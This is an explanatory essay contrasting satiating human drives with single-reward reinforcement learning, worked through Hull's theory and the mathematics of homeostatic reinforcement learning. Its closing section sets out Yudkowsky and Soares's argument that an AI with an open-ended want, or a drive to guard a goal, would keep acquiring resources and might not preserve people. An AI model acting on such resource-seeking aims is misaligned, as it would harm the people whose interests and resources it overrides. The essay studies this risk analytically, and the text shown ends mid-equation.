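# Human drives that satiate compared with AI training on a single reward

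## Drives that satiate and rewards that are maximized

In the psychology of motivation, a drive is a pressure to act that grows as an internal variable, such as body temperature, moves away from its set point, the level the organism works to maintain. As the organism meets the need, more of the same thing becomes less valuable to it, an effect called satiation. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. This definition doesn't include a point at which the program has enough. The safety argument that satiation keeps people moderate and that AI systems have nothing like it is plausible, but it treats several different things as one.

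### A day of hunger, cold and loneliness

A translator who lives alone and works from home wakes after nine hours without food and is not especially hungry. *Timing of Meals and Exercise Affects Hormonal Control of Glucoregulation* reports that people rate their hunger lowest in the morning, despite the overnight fast, and highest in the afternoon. By late morning her hunger is building. Her stomach has emptied and shrunk, so the stretch receptors in its wall are less active, and the vagus nerve quickly carries this change to her brain. Ghrelin, a hormone whose release rises as nutrient levels fall, carries a slower signal through the blood. *Deciphering obesity* describes these mechanisms and treats satiety as the body's baseline and hunger as a periodic departure from it. Some of the rise in ghrelin is learned. In people who eat at fixed hours, ghrelin peaks just before the usual mealtime,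 and *Ghrelin and Glucagon-Like Peptide-1* interprets this peak as a conditioned signal of a coming meal more than as a cause of hunger.

At half past twelve, a woman has read the same sentence three times and is thinking about soup. She could wait, as people do for a lunch break, but she eats. Her stomach stretches, which is the first signal to stop. Then, as *Ultra-Processed Food, Reward System and Childhood Obesity* explains, food moving through the gut triggers the release of hormones that inhibit further eating. By one o'clock she has no desire for a third bowl, though it would have sounded good at noon, and she goes back to the sentence.

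When the heating fails in a woman's home, her body could keep its core temperature near 37°C by shivering, but *Similarities and differences regarding acute anorexia nervosa and semi-starvation* classes shivering as an emergency measure that uses a lot of energy. Before it comes to that, she puts on a sweater because the room has stopped feeling comfortable. *Perception of Thermal Comfort during Skin Cooling and Heating* equates comfort with indifference to the thermal environment, and with the sweater on, she stops thinking about temperature. A second sweater would add little, and a fourth would make her worse off.

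*Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* (Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues, 2023) found that eight hours alone left women about as drained as eight hours without food. Some researchers model the need for company like a thermostat. In the version that *Opioid Regulation of Social Homeostasis* presents, a detector measures how much contact a person has had and how good it was, a control center compares the result with a set point, and corrective behaviour follows. For example, a woman who has spoken to nobody all day might phone a friend, go over for dinner, and be ready to go home after two hours. Had she wanted the day to herself, she might well have stayed in, since in the model that *The role of state feelings of loneliness in the situational regulation* describes, unwanted solitude predicts a search for company. Loneliness usually subsides once people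 have the contact they need, though *Beyond clinical risk* notes that severe loneliness may instead blunt the craving for company.

According to *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, the effort to restore balance in food, water and sleep matches the size of the deficit and ends in satiation. One drive can also inhibit another. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) give the examples of hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour and a calcium shortage reducing an animal's appetite for phosphorus. Someone who is both hungry and cold, and has to choose between eating and putting on a sweater, will probably address the larger deficit first.

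### Hull's drive-reduction theory

In 1943 the Yale psychologist Clark Hull built a general theory of behaviour from this everyday pattern. He proposed that deprivation produces an unpleasant state, called a drive. Relief from the drive is the reward, and it makes whatever behaviour reduced the drive more likely the next time the same need arises. *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* summarises the theory using hunger, thirst and warmth as examples. Keramati and Gutkin describe drive reduction as the dominant theory of motivation in psychology during the 1940s and 1950s.

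Drive-reduction theory then lost ground because it could not easily explain why people work for money, which doesn't itself satisfy a bodily need, or why an animal comes to value a light that predicts food. Anticipation was also hard to explain. Animals eat and drink before they have any measurable deficit, and they shiver at a cue that predicts cold, which moves the body away from its set point when there is no drive to reduce.

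The third objection came from experiments with food that bypasses the mouth. If reward is relief from hunger, nutrients sent straight to the stomach should be as rewarding as a meal. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews studies that tested this. In some, rats that could press a bar to feed themselves through a stomach tube did not press at all. In others, they pressed but earned only about 30% of their normal calories. Rats did work for the infusion when it came with a taste of saccharin, although the taste alone was not enough either. Dogs that received a full day's calories by vein kept eating their usual meals and soon became obese. *Why We Eat Too Much* describes tests in people in which nutrients given by vein changed neither hunger nor fullness.

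Berridge gives even more weight to brain-stimulation experiments from the 1960s. Rats worked to switch on electrodes that also made them start eating or drinking when the experimenter switched them on. If hunger is unpleasant and reward is its removal, a current that makes an animal eat should have been a punishment.

These objections weaken Hull's account of what makes things rewarding more than they weaken the idea that drives satiate. In the incentive theories that replaced Hull's, hunger makes food more attractive and cold makes warmth more attractive, so the value of each still falls as the state passes. The dogs are still a problem for this idea, because they had all the energy they needed and kept eating. This suggests that what stops eating depends on signals from the mouth and gut, and only indirectly on the need for energy. Keramati and Gutkin argue that a drive theory can meet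 the objections about money, anticipation and infused food if it includes reinforcement learning, a learning mechanism from computer science.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

A textbook example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step the robot is in some state, which in the simplest version is only its battery charge, high or low. It takes an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to the charger. It then enters a new state and receives a reward, which is always a single number. The robot gets +1 for each can and −3 if its battery dies during a search and someone has to rescue it. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states, such as "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low."

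The robot's score over time is the return, the sum of its rewards. Designers usually discount the later ones:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the next reward, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a can that arrives ten steps later than another adds about 0.35 times as much to the return. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) repeats the standard formulation, in which the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return, where "expected" means averaged over chance. The robot does not know at first which actions bring reward. It has to try them, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy toward the actions that led to more reward.

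Discounting lowers a reward's value because it comes late, and is easy to mistake for satiation, which would lower it because the agent already had plenty. A robot that picks up one can per step forever has, at $\gamma = 0.9$, a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 10$. The total is finite, but a policy that picks up two cans per step has a return of 20 and counts as better, however many cans are already in the bin.

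Charging the robot's battery is useful only when the charge is low, so it is a little like the translator's lunch. But the robot's reward has no term for a full battery. Charge matters only because the robot loses three points and a chance to collect more cans if the battery runs flat.

### The claim, and what it bundles together

Comparing the translator with the robot suggests that people rarely push one want to an extreme because their drives satiate, and that a system trained on one reward lacks this limit. An outcome is extreme when some quantity goes far past the point where it serves what anyone wanted. For example, the office manager wanted a tidy floor, but after clearing it, the robot starts taking full cans off people's desks.

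The claim could be wrong about people. They may go to extremes more often than it allows, or they may be moderate for some other reason, such as limited time and money or neighbours who object. Being "trained on one reward" may also rule out less than it seems to.

A person has many drives and the robot has one reward, but that reward can combine many quantities. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that an organism's many drives do not refute the idea that a single reward can express an agent's goals, because a fixed formula can combine all the drives into one quantity.

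Adding objectives does not by itself produce moderation either. Suppose the robot earns 2 points for each can it collects and 1 point for each letter it delivers, and each job takes a minute. It will collect cans for as long as there are any. If the value of a can instead drops to half a point after the twentieth, the robot will switch to letters after twenty cans. It has two objectives in both cases, and its behaviour changes because additional cans become worth less than letters.

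The shape of a reward deserves more attention than the number of rewards. The robot in the earlier example only collects cans, and its office needs about twenty picked up each day. We can compare three ways of scoring its daily work.

| Scoring rule | 10 cans | 20 cans | 40 cans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended: one point per can | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Bounded: one point per can, up to 20 points | 10 | 20 | 20 |
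| Peaked: 20 points, minus one for each can above or below 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Only the peaked rule gives the robot a reason to stop. The bounded rule only removes its reason to continue, and a robot that is indifferent between 20 cans and 40 may well bring 40. Some bounded rewards do not even produce indifference. If each further can closed half of the remaining gap to 20 points, the score would never pass 20, but one more can would always raise it slightly. Such a reward is bounded, but the preference it expresses is open-ended, meaning that more resources always allow at least a slightly better result. Body temperature is clearly peaked. Soup is peaked too, though a person can eat somewhat more than the best amount before it hurts.

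Hamidi and Deacon think that biological needs have a further feature that no scalar reward can capture. Because variables such as temperature and acidity have lethal limits, they argue, a drive works more like a condition the organism has to satisfy than like a score. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. If foraging carries a 2% risk of death per day and the budget is 1%, foraging every day exceeds the budget and staying home brings in no food, so the best plan is to toss a coin each morning and forage on heads. But an agent that maximizes an expected reward values the coin toss at the average of the two plain options. The toss can at most tie with the better option, so no choice of reward numbers makes it the unique best plan. This argument seems right, but it does not show that the drive for food satiates. Within its risk budget,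 the animal in the example still prefers more food to less, without limit.

The remaining difference is where an agent with several needs combines them. A designer can combine them in the reward, adding them up before the agent learns anything, which is called scalarization. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) describes such a model by Konidaris and Barto, in which the reward is a sum of Hull-style drives whose weights shift over time to reflect priority. An agent can instead combine its needs when it chooses an action. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes modular agents, made of sub-agents that each learn to serve one need and compete to choose the action.

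For the can robot, scalarization means one learner whose reward combines cans and battery charge. The modular version has a can learner and a battery learner, each of which scores the available actions, and a rule that picks among them. If the rule adds the two scores, a large enough haul of cans can still outweigh the need to recharge a nearly dead battery. Following the learner for whichever need is most urgent prevents this.

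The translator differs from the basic can robot in the number and shape of her objectives, and perhaps also in where they are combined. Comparing the two therefore cannot show which of these differences, if any, restrains her. An agent can also maximize reward and still have a set point to return to. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, for example, the reward is itself the reduction of a drive.

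During training, reward is a signal that an algorithm uses to adjust the system, and it need not be what the resulting system wants, if the system wants anything. A robot trained to collect cans only in offices where every can was red might end up going after red things, and it could keep doing so after training, when it no longer receives any reward. We therefore cannot infer whether a trained system's wants are capped or open-ended from whether its training reward was.

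## The mathematics of homeostatic reinforcement learning

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent earns reward by reducing its drives. Keramati and Gutkin set out the theory in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and expanded it in a 2014 paper. They wanted to combine reinforcement learning, which explains how an animal learns to get reward but takes the reward itself as given, with models of bodily regulation, which explain when an animal needs food but not how it learns to find it.

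### Drive and reward

The theory begins with a list of internal variables, such as blood sugar, water and body temperature. Each has a current level $h_i$ and a set point $h_i^*$. The drive is

$$D(H) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

The drive function raises each variable's distance from its set point to the power $n$, adds up the results, and takes the $m$-th root. The exponents $n$ and $m$ are free parameters. A surplus adds as much to the drive as a shortage of equal size, and the drive is zero only when every variable is at its set point.

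An outcome such as a meal changes the internal state from $H$ to $H + K$. Its reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Suppose $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, and an agent needs only food and is 5 units short of it. Its drive is $\sqrt{5^4} = 25$. One unit of food cuts the shortage to 4 and the drive to 16, so that unit gives a reward of 9. The next four units give rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1. The agent is now at its set point, so a sixth unit creates a surplus and gives a reward of −1.

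If the agent is also 5 units short of water, its drive rises to $\sqrt{625 + 625}$, or about 35.4. The first unit of food lowers the drive to about 29.7, earning about 5.7, compared with 9 when the agent was short only of food. A second unit of food would earn only 3.1, while a unit of water would earn 7.1. An agent that takes the better immediate reward will therefore switch to water, and will keep reducing whichever deficit is larger. No amount of food can make up for thirst in this model. Ending the food shortage completely earns 10.4, and only water can reduce the remaining drive of 25.

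Later models keep the same basic formulation. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) multiplies the reward by a constant, which changes its scale but not the agent's preferences. *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression* uses the original drive function and treats both exponents as free parameters.

### Why maximizing this reward keeps an agent near its set points

Write $D_0$ for the drive at the start, $D_1$ for the drive after one step, and so on. The agent's return, with discount factor $\gamma$, is

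$$G = (D_0 - D_1) + \gamma (D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2 (D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

Every drive after the first appears twice. $D_1$, for example, counts against the agent in the first bracket and in its favour in the second, where $\gamma$ shrinks it a little. What remains of $D_1$ is $-(1-\gamma)D_1$. Collecting the terms in the same way all along the line gives

$$G = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots\right)$$

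The agent cannot change its starting drive, $D_0$, so if $\gamma$ is below 1, it can raise the return only by lowering the discounted sum of later drives. The theory's central result is therefore that the policy that collects the most reward also keeps the agent closest to its set points.

The food example confirms this when $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent eats one unit per step. Its rewards of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 have a discounted sum of 22.2. Its drive after each step is 16, 9, 4, 1 and 0, with a discounted sum of 28.1. Multiplying 28.1 by $1-\gamma = 0.1$ gives 2.8, and subtracting that from the starting drive of 25 gives 22.2.

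The equation also caps the return at the initial drive, because a drive is never negative. The hungry agent can get a return of at most 25, which it does by making up the whole shortage in one step and staying at its set point. An agent that starts satisfied can do no better than zero. The can-collecting robot could always raise its return by collecting more cans, but a warehouse with a thousand units of food wouldn't raise the hungry agent's maximum.

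Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers paths that end at the set point. The same algebra works for an agent that never stops, provided its drives stay bounded. If the run ends while the agent is still hungry, the algebra needs a correction, because no later reward term offsets part of the final drive. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that drive has ten times the weight it would have if the run continued.

Real bodies also use up what they take in. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* criticizes the original model because the internal state stays fixed whenever the agent does nothing. Such an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, repeat the complaint, that the theory turns homeostasis into an episode when it should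 be a continuing goal. Both works let the internal state drift and let time run continuously, and both arrive at the same kind of equation:

$$V = D_0 + \ln(\gamma)\, J$$

Here $V$ is the return and $J$ is the discounted total of the drive over time. The logarithm is negative, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ it is about −0.105, close to the −0.1 in the discrete-time version.

With the drift, the result holds only if the agent is also penalized for growing hungry between meals. Without that penalty, an agent rewarded for eating would do best to starve itself before every meal. Five units eaten at a shortage of 5 would earn 25 points, while five units eaten one at a time, each as soon as the shortage reached 1, would earn 5.

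### What happens without discounting

At $\gamma = 1$, the factor $(1-\gamma)$ is zero, so every drive between the first and the last drops out and the return is the initial drive minus the final one. An agent that starts 5 units short, starves until it is 10 units short, and then eats 10 units loses 75 points and then gains 100. Its total of 25 is the same as if it had eaten 5 units immediately. At $\gamma = 0.9$, moving one unit per step, the detour earns about −14.7 and the direct route about 22.2.

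Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal has to discount future rewards to keep its body stable. They compare the agent to a hill walker who wants to stay low, with height standing for drive. The reward corresponds to total descent minus total ascent, so without discounting it depends only on where the walk starts and ends. They mistakenly say this of the summed height, which is greater for a walk along the ridge than for a walk through the valley between the same endpoints. Without discounting, staying low is still a meaningful goal, but maximizing this reward no longer leads the walker to do it.

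That supports an objection from the peer reviews of Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper. One reviewer thought the discounting argument solved a problem that exists only in the proposed formalism, and that an uncertain future explains more plausibly why animals discount. Keramati and Gutkin responded by withdrawing the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation. The reviewer seems right, because a designer could penalize the agent at every step for its current drive instead of rewarding it for changes in drive, and then the agent's path would affect its total reward with or without discounting.

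Another comment in the reviews was that the equivalence of reward and stability follows from how the theory defines its terms. It does, and the proof takes three lines. The result is still useful, because it tells us what an ordinary learning algorithm will aim for when someone gives it this reward. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, mentions a connection that makes this clearer. Reward shaping is the practice of adding extra feedback that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The homeostatic reward splits into two such parts:

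$$D_t - D_{t+1} = (D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}) - (1-\gamma) D_{t+1}$$

The first part of the reward is a shaping term, which gives the agent immediate feedback on whether its state is improving. The second is a small penalty for the drive that remains, and it alone determines what the agent should do.

Reviewers also objected that an animal cannot learn by trial that a body temperature of 45°C is bad, because reaching it is fatal. Keramati and Gutkin responded with a simulation in which an agent starts 30 units from its set point, with no prior knowledge, and moves one unit up or down in each trial. In a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such agents, each given 1,500 trials, the farthest reached 61 units. The agents stay in bounds because a wandering agent usually steps back before it has gone far, and it learns from each return that the outward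 step was punishing. This suggests that agents can learn to avoid dangers they approach gradually, but every move in the simulation is small and reversible, so it doesn't show that they would avoid a single fatal step.

### How learning answers the objections to Hull

Hull's theory had trouble explaining money, anticipation and food that bypasses the mouth. Money is the easiest of the three to explain, because a reinforcement learning algorithm passes value backwards from a reward to whatever predicts it. A coin or a light can therefore become valuable without itself reducing any drive.

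Keramati and Gutkin illustrate anticipation with an animal that hears a signal and knows that cold will follow. Suppose the cold will lower its temperature by 2 degrees. If the animal waits, it will be 2 degrees below its set point, with a drive of 4 (using the exponents from the food example). If it shivers beforehand and warms up by 1 degree, it will be first 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold, with a drive of 1 each time. Shivering early is better because large deviations produce disproportionately more drive than small ones. When the discount factor is close to 1, the best amount of early warming is close to half the expected drop.

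Rats behaved roughly like this in a 1980 experiment that Keramati and Gutkin use as a test case. The rats received a signal before each daily injection of ethanol, which cools the body. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the rats got the signal without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal.

Infused food requires an extra assumption. The body may take hours to digest a meal, but the animal learns from it at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that taste and smell provide an estimate $\hat{K}$ of what the food will do, and that the animal computes its reward from the estimate:

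$$r = D(H) - D(H + \hat{K})$$

The internal state still changes by the true amount $K$. Food delivered into a vein has no taste, so its estimated benefit is zero and the animal has no reason to work for it. Saccharin is the opposite case, because its taste leads the animal to expect energy that it doesn't provide. The equivalence between reward and stability now holds only if the estimates are right on average.

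In this version, taste determines how rewarding food is, and the food's true content determines when the animal stops. That matches a 1969 experiment on thirsty animals, which would not work for water delivered directly into the stomach but stopped according to the total amount they received by any route. It doesn't match the dogs in Berridge's review, which kept eating despite their infusions. According to the model, the infused calories should have brought the dogs to their set point, where eating more is punishing. Keramati and Gutkin can produce overeating by adding a separate reward term for very palatable food, but ordinary dog food doesn't seem palatable enough to qualify.

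### Four properties and the exponents behind them

Keramati and Gutkin chose the form of the drive function to reproduce four patterns in animal behaviour. Each pattern depends differently on the function's exponents.

| Property, below the set point | Example with n = 4, m = 2 | Holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Dose: a larger portion earns more | At a shortage of 5, one unit earns 9 and two earn 16 | n and m are positive |
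| Deprivation: a portion earns more when the shortage is larger | One unit earns 9 at a shortage of 5 and 3 at a shortage of 2 | n > m |
| Competition: an unrelated need lowers the reward | Thirst cuts the first unit of food from 9 to 5.7 | m > 1 |
| Risk aversion: a sure portion beats a gamble with the same average | Two units for sure earn 16; a coin toss between zero and four averages 12 | n > m |

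For a single need with shortage $x$, the drive is $x^{n/m}$. When $n$ is greater than $m$, this curve gets steeper as $x$ grows, so the first units of food reduce the drive more than the last ones. The same curvature produces risk aversion, because the third and fourth units are worth less than the first and second. With several needs, the curve still bends upward as long as $n$ is also greater than 1.

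Competition comes from the root. Differentiating the drive with respect to one shortage and then another gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 D}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j} = \frac{n^2}{m}\left(\frac{1}{m} - 1\right) x_i^{n-1} x_j^{n-1} S^{\frac{1}{m} - 2}$$

where $S$ is the sum of the shortages raised to the power $n$. Every factor is positive except the bracket, which is negative when $m$ is above 1. A growing thirst then makes each unit of food less rewarding. At $m = 1$ the bracket is zero, the drives simply add up, and thirst has no effect on the value of food. Putting the conditions together gives $n > m > 1$.

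The published versions disagree on several of these details. Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper prints the competition inequality with the wrong sign, which would mean that thirst makes food more rewarding. The surrounding text describes the opposite effect, and both the 2011 paper and the derivative above have the correct sign. In the 2011 paper, Keramati and Gutkin wrongly give the condition as $m > n > 2$. With $m = 4$ and $n = 3$, the five units of food would earn 0.52, 0.55, 0.60, 0.68 and 1.00, so appetite would grow with eating. The 2014 paper also calls the drive an ordinary straight-line distance when both exponents are 1, which is true only when both are 2. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* uses $m$ for the power, prints the root as $r$, and states the condition as $m > n > 1$. If $r$ is a misprint for $n$, this is the 2014 condition with the two letters swapped. A reader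 who combines the formula from one paper with the condition from another will get the wrong behaviour.

When both exponents are 2 and there is a single need, the drive equals the shortage, so the first five units of food each earn a reward of 1 and the sixth earns −1. The agent stops at its set point, but food loses none of its value on the way there. A model can therefore have a set point without gradual satiation.

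A drawback of competition is that it also weakens the penalty for exceeding the set point, just as it weakened the reward for food below it. The derivatives in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* confirm this. An otherwise satisfied agent loses 1 point for a sixth unit of food, while an agent that is 5 units short of water loses only 0.02. The penalty for excess in one variable is therefore weakest when some other need is severe.

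The model's risk aversion only partly matches human behavior. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* describes the model as compatible with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In both, losses weigh more than gains. For the agent that is 5 units short, gaining a unit of food lowers drive by 9, while losing one raises it by 11. But prospect theory also says that people tend to gamble when all their options are losses, and this agent doesn't. Offered a sure loss of 2 units or a coin toss between losing nothing and losing 4, it takes the sure loss, which raises drive by 24 rather than an average of 28. Keramati and Gutkin list this difference in how people treat risk for gains and losses among the things their drive function cannot yet explain.

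### Models that multiply reward by deprivation

Most earlier attempts to make reward depend on need used multiplication. Food has some fixed value, and the model multiplies it by how hungry the agent is. Keramati and Gutkin show that this is a linear approximation of their own reward. In the food example, a portion of $k$ units at a shortage of 5 earns exactly

$$r = 25 - (5 - k)^2 = 10k - k^2$$

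The multiplicative model keeps $10k$ and drops $-k^2$. For small portions the difference is slight, but for large ones it is not.

| Units in a single portion | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward as drive reduction | 9 | 21 | 25 | 16 | 0 | −24 |
| Reward as deprivation times amount | 10 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 120 |

With drive reduction, reward follows an inverted U as portion size increases, peaking at the amount that exactly meets the need. The multiplicative reward has no penalty for overshoot, so the largest available portion always has the highest reward. Keramati and Gutkin propose using this difference to test the two kinds of model experimentally. They add that the multiplicative models cannot produce risk aversion or competition between needs.

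The contrast is smaller for an agent that eats bite by bite. *Reward Bases*, a more recent model of this type, suggests making the multiplier proportional to the set point minus the current level, so that it turns negative when, for example, the body has too much salt. An agent that updates its multiplier after every unit of food would receive rewards of 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 and then −2 for successive units, so it stops at nearly the same point as the drive-reducing agent. The missing penalty for overshooting matters when a single choice can take the agent far beyond what it needs.

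Incentive salience, a theory Berridge helped develop, is also multiplicative. The animal learns a signal's value in a reference state, then multiplies that value by a factor that depends on its present condition. Keramati and Gutkin argue that this cannot explain why a rat warms up before an ethanol injection, because its temperature is still normal when the signal comes, so the rat has no current need that could scale up the value. A reviewer of their first draft had argued the opposite, that incentive salience describes exactly this response to learned value in the absence of need, and that the new theory had reinvented it. The disagreement is partly about which version of incentive salience is meant, since Keramati and Gutkin's argument applies to the published equation but may not apply to a looser reading of the theory.

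A 1994 model by Hugues Bersini, which Keramati and Gutkin mention as a forerunner, uses a punishment instead of the curve. The agent receives the punishment when an internal variable leaves a safe zone. This also keeps the variable within limits, but gives the agent no reason to prefer the middle of the zone to its edge.

### Whether bodies have set points

All this assumes a set point to return to. Some physiologists doubt that one exists, especially for body weight. They think the apparent target is a settling point, a level at which opposing influences happen to balance. In a leaking bucket under a running tap, for example, the water rises until it leaks out as fast as it flows in, then stays at that level, although nothing in the bucket represents the level as a goal.

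Keramati and Gutkin reply that the set-point and settling-point descriptions are mathematically interchangeable. One can write an energy function for the bucket with its minimum at the settling level, and that function serves as the drive. In their response to the reviewers, they call the choice between the two "only a matter of the point of view". This is correct for a single variable in fixed surroundings, but the descriptions differ when the surroundings change. If someone opens the tap further, the water settles at a higher level and nothing brings it back down, whereas an animal that defends a set point would resist the change.

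Body temperature is the best case for a real set point, but it also shows that the distinction between a set point and a balance can blur. The response to the reviewers describes a proposed circuit in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, where some neurons fire faster as the body warms and others fire at a steady rate. The two groups have opposite effects on the neurons that control heating and cooling, and these effects cancel at 37°C. The set point is therefore a balance that the brain uses to correct errors in temperature.

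Allostasis is the idea that the body changes its targets in advance to prepare for what is coming. The model reproduces the behavior of the anticipating rats with a fixed set point and a learned prediction, even though they look like an example of allostasis. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about fever. A high temperature during an infection is an error in one variable, but it helps to end the infection sooner, so accepting it can lower the total drive over time. Keramati and Gutkin see one testable difference between allostasis and their theory. They read allostasis as explaining only reflexes, such as shivering at a signal, while their theory predicts that an animal would also learn to press a lever for warmth when the signal comes.

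Moving set points may still be necessary for other cases, and they would weaken the ceiling on reward, because an agent can always fall short again if experience can raise the level it defends. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that such shifts could explain drug tolerance. They also limit the theory to rewards tied to a regulated variable, leaving out social contact and novelty. By 2025, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* presented a more hopeful case for including the first of these, citing evidence that the hypothalamus tracks social contact much as it tracks food and water.

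### One number with a particular shape

A homeostatic agent is still a maximizer of a single reward, which combines all its needs. This is scalarization, as in the robot with one score for cans and battery charge. The difference lies in how the reward depends on the amount of food. Changing only that dependence is enough to remove the agent's moderation:

| Drive, starting 5 units short of food unless stated | Rewards for seven units in a row |
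|---|---|
| Squared distance from the set point (n = 4, m = 2) | 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 |
| Plain distance from the set point (n = m) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Squared shortage, with any surplus ignored | 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| Squared distance, starting 1,000 units short | 1,999, 1,997, 1,995, 1,993, 1,991, 1,989, 1,987 |

The first two agents stop after five units. The third, like the robot with the bounded score, has no reason to stop. The fourth has a set point and satiates a little with each unit, but for hundreds of units it behaves much like an agent that always seeks more.

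So the restraint depends on where the set point lies and on the shape of the curve around it, and the theory takes both as given. One reviewer of Keramati and Gutkin's paper complained that the exponents were ad hoc. Hamidi and Deacon criticize homeostatic theories more broadly for explaining reward by set points and drive functions, then explaining those only by appeal to evolution. Keramati and Gutkin largely agree, and treat the exponents and set points as tuned by evolution for each species. An artificial agent has no evolutionary history, so its designer has to choose them.

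## Whether satisfied drives remove the reason to acquire more

The homeostatic agent stops eating at its set point because all its needs have set points and nothing threatens its food supply. If either condition fails, an agent may have reason to keep acquiring things after it has met every bodily need. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, make this point in *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

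### One open-ended want among many

Yudkowsky and Soares use oxygen as an example of a satiable want. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air stop caring about getting more. Wealth, pleasant experiences and improvements to the world seem less satiable, since most people would take more of them if they were easy to get. Someone who wants both oxygen and a better world has open-ended wants overall, because once they have enough air, they can still use any remaining resources to improve the world. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have many complicated preferences, and think it likely that at least one of them will be open-ended.

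A small calculation shows how much a single open-ended want can absorb. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, $x$ and $y$, and values the result at

$$U = 1 - e^{-x} + 0.001y$$

The first unit of $x$ is worth 0.63 and a unit of $y$ is worth only 0.001, so the agent starts with $x$. Each further bit of $x$ is worth less, and at $x = \ln 1000$, or about 6.9 units, it is worth no more than the same amount of $y$. The agent puts the remaining 93.1 units, or 93% of its resources, into $y$, even though about 91% of its utility comes from $x$. With a million units, it would still put only 6.9 into $x$.

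If the agent had only six units, it would spend them all on $x$. Someone who observed it only while it was poor would have no evidence that it wanted $y$.

Diminishing returns on $y$ make little difference. If we replace $0.001y$ with $0.001\ln(1+y)$, so that each unit of $y$ is worth less than the one before, the agent still spends 88.6 units on it. The agent stops only when another unit of $y$ is worth nothing, or at least less than what the agent must give up to get it.

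The inference from having many wants to probably having an open-ended one is less secure. If an agent has 100 wants, and each independently has a 1% chance of being open-ended, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. But wants that come from the same process, whether evolution or training, may well be alike in whether they satiate, in which case having many of them adds much less risk.

An AI that cared a little about human welfare might still not preserve people as they are. If $y$ stood for human welfare in the calculation, an AI that gave it a weight of one thousandth would spend most of its resources on it. But in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with some human-like values is not the same as an AI with all of our values at a low weight. Its other preferences would distort a small preference for preserving people, and it might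 want to edit people before preserving them. Wants may therefore not simply add up, as they do in the formula. The argument for open-endedness holds even if they don't, as long as more resources still allow a better result once the agent has satisfied everything else.

### Certainty and permanent defence

Even an agent with only one desire, and a limit to how much it wants, may find uses for a lot of resources. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that only wants a particular car to be red. After painting the car, the AI could still spend energy making extra sure that it is red and defending it against anyone who might paint it blue.

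Suppose a red car is worth 1 point and the agent is 99% sure it has succeeded. If each check halves the remaining doubt, the first adds 0.005 points to the expected score and the second adds 0.0025. All the checks together can never add more than 0.01 points, but even if the car is already red, another check always adds something because the agent can become slightly more confident.

The number of checks the agent makes depends on the penalty for each check and how much each check reduces its doubt. With a penalty of 0.0001 points per check, the agent makes six. If the penalty is 100,000 times smaller, it makes 23, which is hardly extreme. But if doubt falls more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of its original level, the agent makes nine checks at the larger penalty and about 3,160 at the smaller one. The certainty argument is therefore strongest when the penalty for effort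 is very small and some doubt persists through repeated checks.

Defence can be more demanding, because a threat may return every day. Consider a fully fed homeostatic agent with a drive of zero. Each day it has a probability $q = 0.01$ of losing its food supply for good, after which its drive stays at 25, the level for a shortage of 5 units. By day $t$ it has lost its food with probability $1-(1-q)^t$, so the expected discounted sum of its drives is

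$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \cdot 25\left[1-(1-q)^t\right] = 25\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-q)}\right]$$

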